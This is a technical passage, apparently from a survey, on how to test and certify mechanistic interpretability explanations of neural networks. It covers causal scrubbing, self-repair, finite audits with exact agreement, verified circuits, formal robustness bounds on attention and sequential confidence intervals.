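where each P is a part, each m is a dial between 0 and 1, and the last term is a catch-all for everything the parts leave out. With every dial at 1, W′ equals W. On the selected inputs, an optimiser turns down the catch-all and any parts that supposedly don't matter, looking for the settings that do the most damage. Training then adjusts the parts to keep the output as stable as possible. On all other inputs, the catch-all stays on.

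Vigouroux and Sharkey used this to isolate how the four-block model handles CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 parts, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, using about 7% of the computation. A model made of these parts alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. A divergence of 0.6 is still large, equivalent to assigning 55% probability to an answer the original model was certain of.

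They also studied a 12-block model with 85 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. The selected inputs were two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to these lines erased both completions, while divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

In a harder test, Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of parts and swapped the directions those parts write to. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training hadn't optimised for this result, and the researchers tried no other pairs, so it is good evidence that the parts carry these associations. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens.

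To judge whether a part matters on other text, they used the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens. This is stricter than an average, but it still leaves out the worst 1%, or over 1,000 tokens. It would therefore miss the refusals in the earlier calculation, which occur at one token in 10,000.

The number of parts also depends on which inputs a researcher selects. In the four-block model, the two import lines need 77 parts in the targeted decomposition but activate 1,708 in the full one. Parts that are always active together on the selected inputs can merge into one. This makes a narrow explanation shorter but hides distinctions that matter on other inputs.

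### Replacing attention heads with Python

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention patterns with Python programs. They showed a language model examples of how an attention head distributes its attention and asked it to write a function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150.

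A program's score compares its predicted attention weights with the real ones. It is the sum of the smaller weight at each position divided by the sum of the larger weight at each position. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on one word and 0.3 on another, and the program puts all of it on the first, the score is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.54. Each head was matched with the best program from the whole library, which was usually one written for a different head.

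Replacing the best-matched 25% of attention heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, a loss increase of about 0.15 per token, on the simple stories used to write the programs. A quarter of the heads is 36 in GPT-2 small, 176 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 168 in Llama-3B. On multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy held up until programs had replaced 30% to 40% of heads.

These figures overstate how much the programs explain. A program supplies only the attention pattern, so the original weights still determine what information the head copies. Many of the replaced heads also seem to do very little. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did about as well as replacing them until roughly a quarter were gone. In GPT-2, deletion and replacement gave nearly indistinguishable benchmark results until about half the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads they replaced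 mostly attend to the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

Replacing heads with programs works better than deleting them once the replacements reach heads that matter. Programs of the wrong type did far worse than either, raising perplexity by over 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. A replacement score should therefore always be reported with the score for removing the component, since only the difference between the two is evidence for the explanation.

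### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, an explanation has to meet two conditions:

- If it treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other must not hurt performance.
- If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with its value on a randomly chosen input must not hurt performance.

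An explanation might describe a neuron as indicating whether a string began with a double quotation mark. Under the first condition, the neuron's value on one double-quoted string must work equally well on any other. If the exact value also carries information, the explanation fails even though it is roughly right.

The second condition is stricter than replacing a node with its average. Suppose a node is considered irrelevant, but its value adds directly to the right answer's lead, which is 0.5 when the node is at 0. The node's value is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest. Its average is 0, so when the average replaces it, the lead is 0.5 and the circuit passes. With random values, the lead is 1.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so the circuit gives the wrong answer on half the trials.

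Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully pass. Some meet the first condition on some tasks, but in early experiments the second was much harder to satisfy than the test with averages. They defend using averages by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. They also show that removing the circuit from the full model ruins performance on the task. Drori's nonsense circuit weakens the first argument, because an optimiser can search for the rare ablations that help.

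Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse study, defends trying to understand networks fully, but writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics, and Gao measures progress by how strict a metric they can use and still get a useful score. Metrics that every method fails can't show which method is best, but they do show that a good score on a weaker metric isn't evidence of a complete explanation.

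### Self-repair

When researchers test a model by removing one component, later components sometimes compensate by performing part of its function. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023, and it is also known as self-repair.

Removing components one at a time can understate their importance when two of them do the same job. Suppose two attention heads each add 5 to the right answer's logit, and the only other answer stays at 0. With both heads, the right answer's probability is 99.995%. Removing either one lowers it to 99.3%, so each looks unimportant, but removing both lowers it to 50%. With self-repair, the second head also becomes more active when the first is missing, so removing one head may change the probability even less.

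Removing components one at a time can make important ones look useless. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) finds that removing a single cross-layer transcoder feature usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B, so ranking features by these effects left the rest in random order.

The opposite mistake is to accept a circuit that contains only one of the two heads. This circuit passes the replacement test because one head is enough, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. Methods that reward small explanations make this mistake more likely. If someone then deleted the circuit to make the model forget a fact, the other head might still supply it.

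Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such hidden copies by removing each part twice, once from the full model and once from the explanation running alone. If the removal damages the explanation far more, something outside it was probably compensating in the full model. They first tried this on a toy model that they had forced to learn the same copying task in two separate layers, and found that the decomposition had missed many of the redundant parts. The decomposition of the two import lines appeared complete, but the CSS one seemed to have missed some mechanisms. The check works for only a small fraction of parts, because removing the part must barely damage the full model but clearly damage the explanation.

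Layer normalisation can also hide the damage done by pruning. Drori found that pruning shrinks the activations that reach the final normalisation step, which then scales them up by a larger factor. A few surviving nodes can therefore influence the answer as much as many nodes did before. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On new prompts, fixing the scale made circuits behave more like the full model in the larger of two models, but less like it in the smaller.

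Removing components in pairs would reveal a single backup but would miss a function with three copies. The number of pairs also grows quickly. The attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs, and a transcoder with 10 million features has about 50 trillion.

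## Requiring exact agreement on a finite list of tests

An explanation can score well on average and still fail on the inputs that matter most. A finite audit avoids this problem by requiring agreement on every test in a fixed list, though a pass by itself guarantees nothing about inputs outside the list.

The audit's author should finish the list before anyone looks for an explanation. Otherwise it is easy to leave out the tests that the explanation would fail, even without meaning to. For a model that closes quotation marks in code, the audit might look like this:

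| Part of the audit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | 1,000 prompts with one unclosed quotation mark, drawn at random from a stated source |
| Readout | Which of two tokens, the single or the double quotation mark, has the higher logit |
| Interventions | For 5,000 listed pairs of prompts, copy one attention head's output from the first prompt to the second |
| Meaning of ablation | Replace a component's output with its average over the 1,000 prompts |
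| Pass rule | The same token as the model on every prompt and after every intervention |
| Unseen cases | Another 1,000 prompts from the same source, for use once the explanation is final |

### What each choice costs

Exact agreement is easier to reach on a narrow list of inputs, but the resulting claim is less useful. A longer list takes more computation and can still contain few distinct tests. Somani found that a pilot list of 128 prompts contained only 16 templates, each appearing eight times.

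A narrow readout ignores most of what the model does. If the model gives a comma 90% probability, a double quotation mark 6% and a single one 4%, the readout in the table counts this as choosing the double mark. Comparing all the logits would show that the comma was most likely, but hardly any short explanation could then match the model exactly. The code that extracts the answer is also part of the readout. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied two extraction rules to the same text from one model. The model's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other.

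Without interventions, an audit can test only the outputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes two networks that fit the same recorded data but gave opposite results under each of the first four interventions. The study's method picks interventions for which its candidate explanations predict different results. In one case, every candidate wrongly predicted that flipping an internal bit would change the output. Because the predictions were the same, the method never tested the flip and did not detect that the network bypassed the bit. An audit should therefore also include some interventions whose results seem obvious. Interventions can require a lot of computation. Copying one component's activation between every ordered pair of 1,000 prompts takes 999,000 runs.

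No way of ablating a component is neutral. Setting its output to zero is easy to reproduce, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Replacing the output with an average makes the result depend on which prompts are averaged. Replacing it with the value from a paired prompt hides whatever the two prompts have in common. Gao and colleagues found this on a task where both prompts in a pair used the same variable name. The test did not measure the part of the circuit that copied the name, so circuits got good scores too easily.

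The choice of ablation also affects results other than faithfulness scores. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well removing heads one at a time identifies backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.60 when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and 0.75 when averages did. An author can specify one kind of ablation for the pass rule and also report results for others. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly measures the effect of a fixed set of heads under removal and under two directions of patching.

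The pass rule should compare answers one by one, because two models can have the same total score and still disagree on individual questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those 145. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a maximum allowed difference declared in advance.

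If no errors are allowed, one odd prompt can also disqualify a useful explanation. For continuous readouts, a stated tolerance may be more sensible. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an explanation to predict how much an intervention will change a logit, to within a fixed margin, before anyone runs the intervention.

If the audit compares circuits, the pass rule also has to specify how to break ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, picked the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each of two models and divided the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both sets. With only the tie-breaking rule changed, the average overlap was 0.666 when they broke ties by head number and 0.028 when they broke them at random.

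The author should also check that the tests aren't too easy, because passing an audit would mean little if random circuits often passed it too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100.

### Freezing the list and keeping unseen cases

To show that the list hasn't changed, its author can publish a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the analysis stops if any of the study's scripts differs from its frozen version. The files aren't public, so outsiders can't check them yet, but if they were released, the published hashes would reveal any later changes.

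A hash doesn't show that the list is any good, or that the author hadn't already tried an explanation on it. Freezing the list also locks in its mistakes. Singh published necessary changes as dated amendments, which lets readers judge whether a change was convenient.

Unseen cases work only once. If a researcher looks at the results and then changes the explanation, the same prompts can no longer be used to test how the explanation does on new ones, so the researcher has to collect more.

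### Four properties that a program can check

Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* goes further than most work in turning claims about circuits into exact, checkable statements. The explanation is a short reference program, such as "close the string with the same kind of mark that opened it". A solver searches the declared domain for a counterexample, which would disprove the claim. If the solver shows that none exists, the claim is proved for that domain.

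Write D for the declared domain, C(x) for the token that the circuit chooses on input x, and P(x) for the reference program's choice. Somani checks four properties:

- Agreement: C(x) = P(x) for every x in D.
- Necessity: for each connection in the circuit, setting its contribution to zero changes C(x) for at least one x in D.
- Invariance: C(x) = C(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in ways that the author has declared irrelevant.
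- Robustness: C(x) stays the same for every x in D even if all the numbers that enter the circuit's last step change at once, each by up to ε.

Exact agreement on the tests only requires the circuit to match the reference program. If the model makes a mistake that the circuit doesn't, the circuit still passes. Matching the model is a separate condition, and Somani warns that a circuit fitted only to the program may not be the mechanism the model uses.

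A circuit can satisfy necessity without being the smallest possible, since a different circuit with fewer connections might also do the task. Invariance follows from agreement if the reference program ignores the irrelevant details. Robustness adds the most, because it covers infinitely many small changes and no finite list of runs could establish it.

### A model with 8,000 parameters

Somani first trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model had to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark in one task, and between a square and a curly closing bracket in the other. Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so the audit could cover all of them. A three-connection circuit for quotation marks and a six-connection circuit for brackets passed all four checks with ε set to 0.01.

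When Somani retrained the same design, the solver could no longer establish robustness. The model used a normalisation step made up of straight-line pieces, and on 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, a small change could move the computation from one piece to another. The solver's method couldn't handle that move, so the result was "unknown", although no change that Somani tried altered the model's choice. A version without normalisation passed. A failed proof can therefore reflect a limit of the proof method rather than a fault in the explanation.

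### Looking for an exact circuit at the scale of GPT-2

Somani replaced the attention and activation functions in a model the size of GPT-2 small with ones that are easier for a solver to handle. After training, Somani fine-tuned the model to remove all 25 layer normalisation steps, which raised its loss by 0.0087. Together, these changes left the loss about 0.07 higher than that of an ordinary model trained in the same way.

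Somani then searched for small circuits for the same two tasks and tested them on new prompts. After each round, Somani added the new prompts to the set used to find circuits and wrote fresh ones for the next test.

| Round | Prompts for finding the circuits | New prompts | Quotation-mark circuit right | Bracket circuit right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
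| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit in round A had been right on all 256 prompts that Somani used to find it. Using more prompts to choose circuits helped, but not enough. For round C, Somani changed the selection rule to favour circuits with a wide margin on their worst prompt over circuits with few connections. The quotation-mark circuit then had 17 connections and got one prompt wrong.

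The bracket circuit finally got every new prompt right because it left out so little of the model. It had 340 connections and kept all 144 attention heads. The two tasks follow the same rule and differ mainly in their symbols, so Somani attributes the difference in results to how this model distributes the computation across its parts, not to the difficulty of the tasks.

### Programs that the model learned to bypass

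Since the search had failed to find a small exact circuit, Somani tried to build one. The method replaces an attention head's learned pattern with a short program that depends only on the tokens and their positions. Further training then has to repair any damage from the replacement.

This had already gone wrong in the 8,000-parameter model. In one run, ordinary training restored the model's behaviour almost perfectly, but the model could do the task without the programs. Somani then trained it so that removing a program would worsen its performance, and the mechanism moved to a later attention head. The circuits passed only after Somani replaced that head too and trained the model to depend on the programs both separately and together.

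In a GPT-2-scale model, Somani replaced two attention heads from the quotation-mark circuit with programs. Two training runs of 10,000 steps failed to restore exact behaviour. A corrected version succeeded, but the full model made the same choices even with both programs removed.

To find out where this bypass came from, Somani tested the model as it was before any programs were added. With the two original heads removed, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. So the bypass already existed for 98% of the prompts, and training had extended it to the other 24. With the whole circuit removed, the model was right on only 710 prompts, not far above the 640 it would get by always choosing the same mark.

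To solve this, Somani froze and hashed every weight outside the program heads, so that only weights acting on a program's output could change. With the programs switched off, those weights have no effect, and the model behaves exactly as it did before the training. Training therefore can't create a new bypass or widen the old one. Adjusting two numbers, one for the strength of each program's output, was enough to get all 1,280 prompts right. Somani kept a version with more adjustable weights because it was slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

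### The three-connection circuit

The declared domain was the 1,280 prompts from round C, half for each kind of quotation mark. When Somani extracted the circuit again, one of the two program heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the remaining program head and finally to the logits. The results were:

| Property | Result |
| --- | --- |
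| Agreement | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Necessity | Deleting any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts |
| Robustness | Holds on every prompt for ε = 0.01; the smallest certified radius is 0.01515 |

The certified radius is the largest ε for which the choice on a given prompt is provably safe. The whole check took 66.61 seconds, while an earlier encoding took about 494 seconds just to set up a single prompt. The check was fast because a program replaces the learned attention pattern and the circuit has no normalisation. For any one prompt, the circuit therefore reduces to sums of exact fractions, and the solver does not have to search. The proof applies to this fractional version, whose logits differed from those of the running circuit by at most about 10⁻⁸.

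This result is exact, but it applies to a rebuilt model. Somani doesn't claim that the original attention heads followed the program, or that the original model had a circuit with three connections. The rebuilt model is also slightly worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 25.57 compared with 24.67 before the programs were inserted.

The circuit doesn't fully explain how even the rebuilt model chooses a quotation mark. Without the programs, the backup route still gives the right answer on 1,256 prompts. The count of three connections also treats the first MLP as a single unit. An MLP in a model of this size has about 4.7 million weights, and the reference program doesn't describe what they do.

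One of Somani's planned tests required each program head to be necessary on its own, but one head wasn't. Somani replaced that test with others, including the removal of both heads together, and openly explained why. A frozen audit is supposed to prevent this kind of change, although it mattered less here because the final circuit dropped the redundant head.

The solver found a short artificial input, outside the 1,280 prompts, on which the claim fails. Somani kept this input as a record of where the guarantee ends.

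### What a pass proves

Passing proves that the explanation agrees with the model on every test in the list, for the declared readout. This can be useful even without any wider claim. Somani's essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues that debugging needs such guarantees, which hold without exception on a limited domain.

Whether a pass says anything about other inputs depends on how the author chose the tests. Suppose they are an independent random sample, and the explanation was final before anyone drew it. If the explanation is wrong on a share p of all inputs, it passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

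p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula to bound the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. For 1,280 tests without a failure, p is about 0.234%, or 1 in 430. An explanation with a higher failure rate would fail the audit at least 95% of the time.

The limit shrinks only in proportion to the number of tests, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. An explanation that is wrong only about the refusals in the earlier example, which make up 1 token in 10,000, would pass a random audit of 1,280 tokens 88% of the time.

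The limit also applies only to the distribution from which the sample was drawn. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation's error as an average over a stated distribution of questions, which can include interventions. If a researcher samples prompts at random but picks the interventions by hand, the limit covers new prompts under those interventions but not other interventions.

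A hand-built list of any length gives no such limit, because it may contain only inputs on which the explanation happens to be right, as in the parity example. The 0.23% figure doesn't apply to Somani's circuit, because a fixed procedure generated the 1,280 prompts and Somani used all of them to choose the program and adjust the weights.

Round A shows how badly the formula can mislead when applied to prompts used in choosing the explanation. The bracket circuit was right on all 256 of those prompts, which would suggest a failure rate below 1.2%, but it failed on 3.5% of the new prompts.

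In a separate experiment on small circuits, Somani found a program for tracking quotation marks that matched the circuit on every example used to find it. The solver then found that when the three-token input was a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

### The lookup-table objection

A table that lists all 1,280 prompts with the model's answers also agrees with the model on every one, but it explains nothing. The post *why do mechanistic interpretability* uses another trivial case, the model as an interpretation of itself, to ask what else we want from an interpretation.

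The simplest defence is to test on unseen cases, because the table has no answer for a prompt that isn't in it. Testing interventions also helps, because a table of ordinary answers doesn't predict what happens when someone changes an activation. However, the table's author could add those results too.

Requiring the explanation to be short also helps, and a standard argument from learning theory shows how much. Suppose the prompts are a random sample but the author looks for the explanation after seeing them. There are at most 2ᵏ explanations that are k bits long. The probability that any of them has a failure rate above p and still passes all n tests is at most 2ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below 5%, it is enough that

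p = (k ln 2 + ln 20) / n.

With 1,280 tests, an explanation of 100 bits (about 12 characters of text) has a limit of 5.6%. A lookup table needs at least one bit per prompt, so k is at least 1,280 and the limit is about 70%. That is worse than guessing between two tokens, so the table's perfect score is no evidence about new prompts.

This works only if whoever writes the explanation fixes its language in advance. Otherwise, they could choose a language with a built-in command for closing quotation marks, and the explanation of that task would be a single word regardless of what the model does internally.

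### Proposals for shared guidelines

Researchers currently design their own versions of such tests, which makes their results hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of how a network carries out the same operation. A third study found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared directly because of the methods used.

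Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, partial results and criticism of individual experiments at any time. They give the example of a researcher who re-tested a well-known GPT-2 circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The result appeared in a comment under a blog post, where few people would find it. On the platform, the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would trace each claim to the evidence it depends on and warn readers if that evidence no longer held.

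The draft guidelines include repeating a study with other metrics, prompts and random seeds, and first trying a method on models whose mechanism is already known. An explanation fails if it still "works" after the model's weights are randomised.

They also describe an imaginary audit of a model that marks patients' descriptions of possible heart attacks as urgent. The auditors record the exact model and code, check the prompts, and reproduce the main results on new ones. They find no problems until they examine the readout, the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that restoring a component raises this probability from 20% to 30%, while "non-urgent" rises from 10% to 20%. The component seems to favour "urgent", but the lead of "urgent" over "non-urgent", measured in logits, has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41. The auditors therefore reject the study's conclusion.

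Freezing the audit wouldn't have prevented that error, because the frozen audit could have included the wrong readout. Guidelines could help researchers choose a better readout, but they don't require exact agreement. Under the draft criterion, a circuit must preserve the model's behaviour within a small tolerance set in advance.

Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model reads a written explanation and looks for evidence on ten points. An explanation of a toy circuit passed eight but gave no evidence of repeating the work with different random seeds or checking how ties affected the pruning. Sheng and Fu's comparison shows how much ties can matter. The tool's main weakness is that it only reads the text and doesn't rerun experiments, so a confident report of a bad experiment could score well.

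Lan and colleagues argue that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing them should never count as proof that a study is right. They offer this as a reply to critics who might say that the field is too young for standards, or that standards would discourage new methods. They haven't yet tested the platform or attracted users, and they leave open who would enforce the guidelines. Revising the guidelines could also conflict with frozen audits, unless auditors state which version each audit follows.

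Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the narrower proposal that researchers who claim a component causes a behaviour should list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one, and say what would change if it were false. One such assumption is that an intervention doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. An explanation could pass every test in a finite audit even if this assumption were false.

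As evidence that authors rarely do this, Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions. But the people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed such a section. A smaller check of ten papers, which included the main text, also found none, though six papers discussed some of their assumptions.

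## Extending a guarantee beyond the tests that were run

Researchers can extend a guarantee beyond a fixed list of tests in two ways. They can prove that an explanation holds throughout a continuous region around each tested input, or they can test it on a random sample and infer how often it holds in the whole population, with a stated probability of error.

### Regions around tested images

Changing an image's pixel values by amounts too small to see can produce infinitely many neighbouring images. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that stay close to the full model on all of them.

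Around a tested image x, the region contains every image whose pixel values all lie within a radius ε of those of x. Let G(z) be the full model's logit for the right class on an image z. Let C(z) be the circuit's logit for that class when everything outside the circuit stays at zero. The circuit is input-robust if

|G(z) − C(z)| ≤ δ

for every z in the region, where δ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

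To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one network that reads a single image and outputs the logits of both. A standard verification tool then computes limits on the difference between the logits over the whole region. If the limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. The tool either proves the property, finds a violation or runs out of time.

A second guarantee deals with the choice of ablation. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if its output on x stays within δ of the model's, no matter which image in the region supplies the values for the rest of the network. A researcher then doesn't have to justify setting those values to zeros or averages, because the guarantee covers every value that the images can produce.

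The search starts from the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping each removal if the circuit still passes. An ordinary search tests the circuit only on three images, while the verified search tests it on the regions around them. These are the average results for input-robustness:

| Task | Components in the model | Size of ordinary circuits | Share of these that hold throughout the regions | Size of verified circuits | Time per verified circuit |
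| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits hold throughout the regions by construction, and they are only slightly larger. But the ordinary search takes less than half a second, and three images are a very weak test. The table doesn't show how a search that also tried thousands of altered images would have performed.

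Results for patching were similar. Of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with zeros or averages, 33% to 63% passed for every value in the range, depending on the task. These percentages exclude cases where the tool timed out, which made up 31% of the CIFAR-10 comparisons.

The guarantee allows an error of up to δ, which was 2 logits for digits and photographs. An error of that size can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 7. The results also depend on the readout. When the circuit only had to keep half of the model's original lead over the second-placed digit, 73% of ordinary circuits held throughout the regions, but the verified circuits had 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2 for the ordinary ones.

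Wider regions require larger circuits. On the digits, the verified circuits had about 16 neurons at a radius of 0.01 and about 29 at a radius of 0.05. The whole network has only 31 neurons, so the larger circuits explain very little about it. Each circuit also covers only the neighbourhoods of its own three images, and the next three images get a different circuit.

### Circuits that get worse as they grow

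Removing components one at a time can leave a larger circuit than necessary. In a smaller version of an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of three components by XOR. The first component outputs x₂, and the other two both output x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

The first component alone would be a perfect circuit. But if the search removes either copy of x₁, the other is no longer cancelled and the output is wrong. If it removes the first component, the output is always 0. Removing any one component fails, so the search keeps all three.

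If the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, the search can't end with a circuit that contains a smaller passing circuit. Suppose it did. Some component would then be in the final circuit but not in the smaller one. When the search tried to remove that component, the remaining components still included the smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed. The search would then have removed the component, so it couldn't be in the final circuit.

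Monotonicity also gives a lower limit on the size of any passing circuit. If removing some group of components from the model makes it fail, every passing circuit contains at least one member of that group. So the smallest passing circuit must be at least as large as the smallest set that includes a member of each such group. On the digits, some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched this limit.

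Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic under three conditions. The circuit must be robust to simultaneous changes in the input and the patched values. The region for patched values must contain the region for inputs. Any mixture of activations from two images in the patching region must also arise from a single image in that region.

The last condition is hard to meet. In a plain layered network, the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so a single image usually can't match one image's values in the first layer and a different image's values in the second. The proof of minimality may therefore not apply to these networks. The robustness guarantees don't depend on this condition, because the tool checks them directly.

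### Attention patterns in pretrained language models

Text changes by whole tokens, but a language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and these numbers can vary continuously. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε at the same time. They then try to certify three properties of an attention head throughout this region:

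- the same token, or the same few tokens, always get the most attention;
- a chosen set of tokens always gets at least a stated share of the attention;
- the entropy of the attention, which measures how evenly the head spreads it, stays within stated limits.

The first property can be checked by comparing attention scores, since the token with the highest score gets the most attention. In the first layer of a model without earlier normalisation, a score is the product of two quantities that each change linearly with the embeddings. The difference between another token's score and the top token's score is therefore a quadratic function of the changes in the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues put an upper limit on this function by taking the worst case for each term. If the limit is below zero for every other token, the top token stays the same throughout the region. GPT-2 normalises the embeddings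 first, which adds another term to the limit.

The attention weights also have to add up to 1, which tightens the bounds. Suppose the weight on token A is between 0.5 and 0.7, on B between 0.25 and 0.5, and on C between 0.1 and 0.3. Taken separately, these limits allow A and B to tie at 0.5. But the weights on A and C add up to at least 0.6, so the weight on B is at most 0.4 and always less than the weight on A.

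The table shows how often the top token was certified to stay the same. The last column gives the share of cases in which neither random sampling nor a deliberate search for harmful changes altered the top token.

| Model and layer | ε | Certified | No change found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
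| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The method works well in the first layer of GPT-2 small but misses many apparently stable cases in the second. It also takes about 45 minutes per prompt on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

Certification can separate heads that look alike on ordinary prompts. Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer of GPT-2 small, as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences they wrote with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they could certify the top token on all 60 sentences for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1. At 0.001 the counts were 57 and 0, and at 0.002 they couldn't certify either head on any sentence. Failing to certify a head doesn't prove that its attention changes. But the search for harmful changes shows that the first-layer limits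 could be only slightly better, so most of the difference between the heads is probably real.

A head can be stable without being important. In a two-head model with 1,218 parameters, Zhang and colleagues used the certified bounds to find the head whose attention hardly responded to the input, and removed it. Over 20 training runs, models pruned this way were 84.5% accurate under attack, compared with 78.5% when they used a standard gradient measure to choose the head.

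Zhang and colleagues fully prove only their first-layer results. For later layers, they replace the preceding layers with a linear approximation around the prompt, estimate its error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of up to 2. They describe all their certified results as sound, and a search of 450 cases found no counterexample. That is good evidence, but the later-layer results are not proofs, because an error limit estimated from samples can be too low.

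The regions are also tiny. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of a different token. Each region therefore contains infinitely many sets of embeddings but only one actual prompt, because changing even a single word leads outside it.

They moved closer to covering real changes of wording with BERT-tiny. For each of three sets of five paraphrases, they built a region containing all five sentences and everything between them, up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual region. In the first layer, they could certify the top token in 43% to 57% of cases for one attention head and 0% to 57% for the other. These guarantees cover several real sentences, but only ones that someone had already written, and only in a very small model.

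### Confidence bounds that allow repeated checks

If a random sample passes a finite audit, researchers can put an upper bound on the failure rate in the source it came from. They can bound an average score in the same way if they describe the source and the interventions precisely.

The usual confidence interval requires the researcher to fix the number of tests in advance. In practice, people often check the score after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when it looks good enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a score that is high by luck, so the real probability of error is higher than the stated one.

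Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers bounds that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The scores have to lie between 0 and 1. For a number of tests n fixed in advance, the true average is within

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − α. To allow a look after every test, Asiaee divides the allowed error among all possible values of n, and replaces α by 6α/(π²n²). These shares add up to α, so the chance that any of the infinitely many intervals is wrong is at most α. After 5,000 tests with α at 0.05, the margin is 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.9.

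A method based on betting usually gives tighter bounds. To test a candidate value m for the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each test, bets that the score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the odds are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20, the researcher can therefore rule out m with an error probability of at most 5%. After doing this for every m, the values that remain form an interval, which shrinks quickly if the scores vary little.

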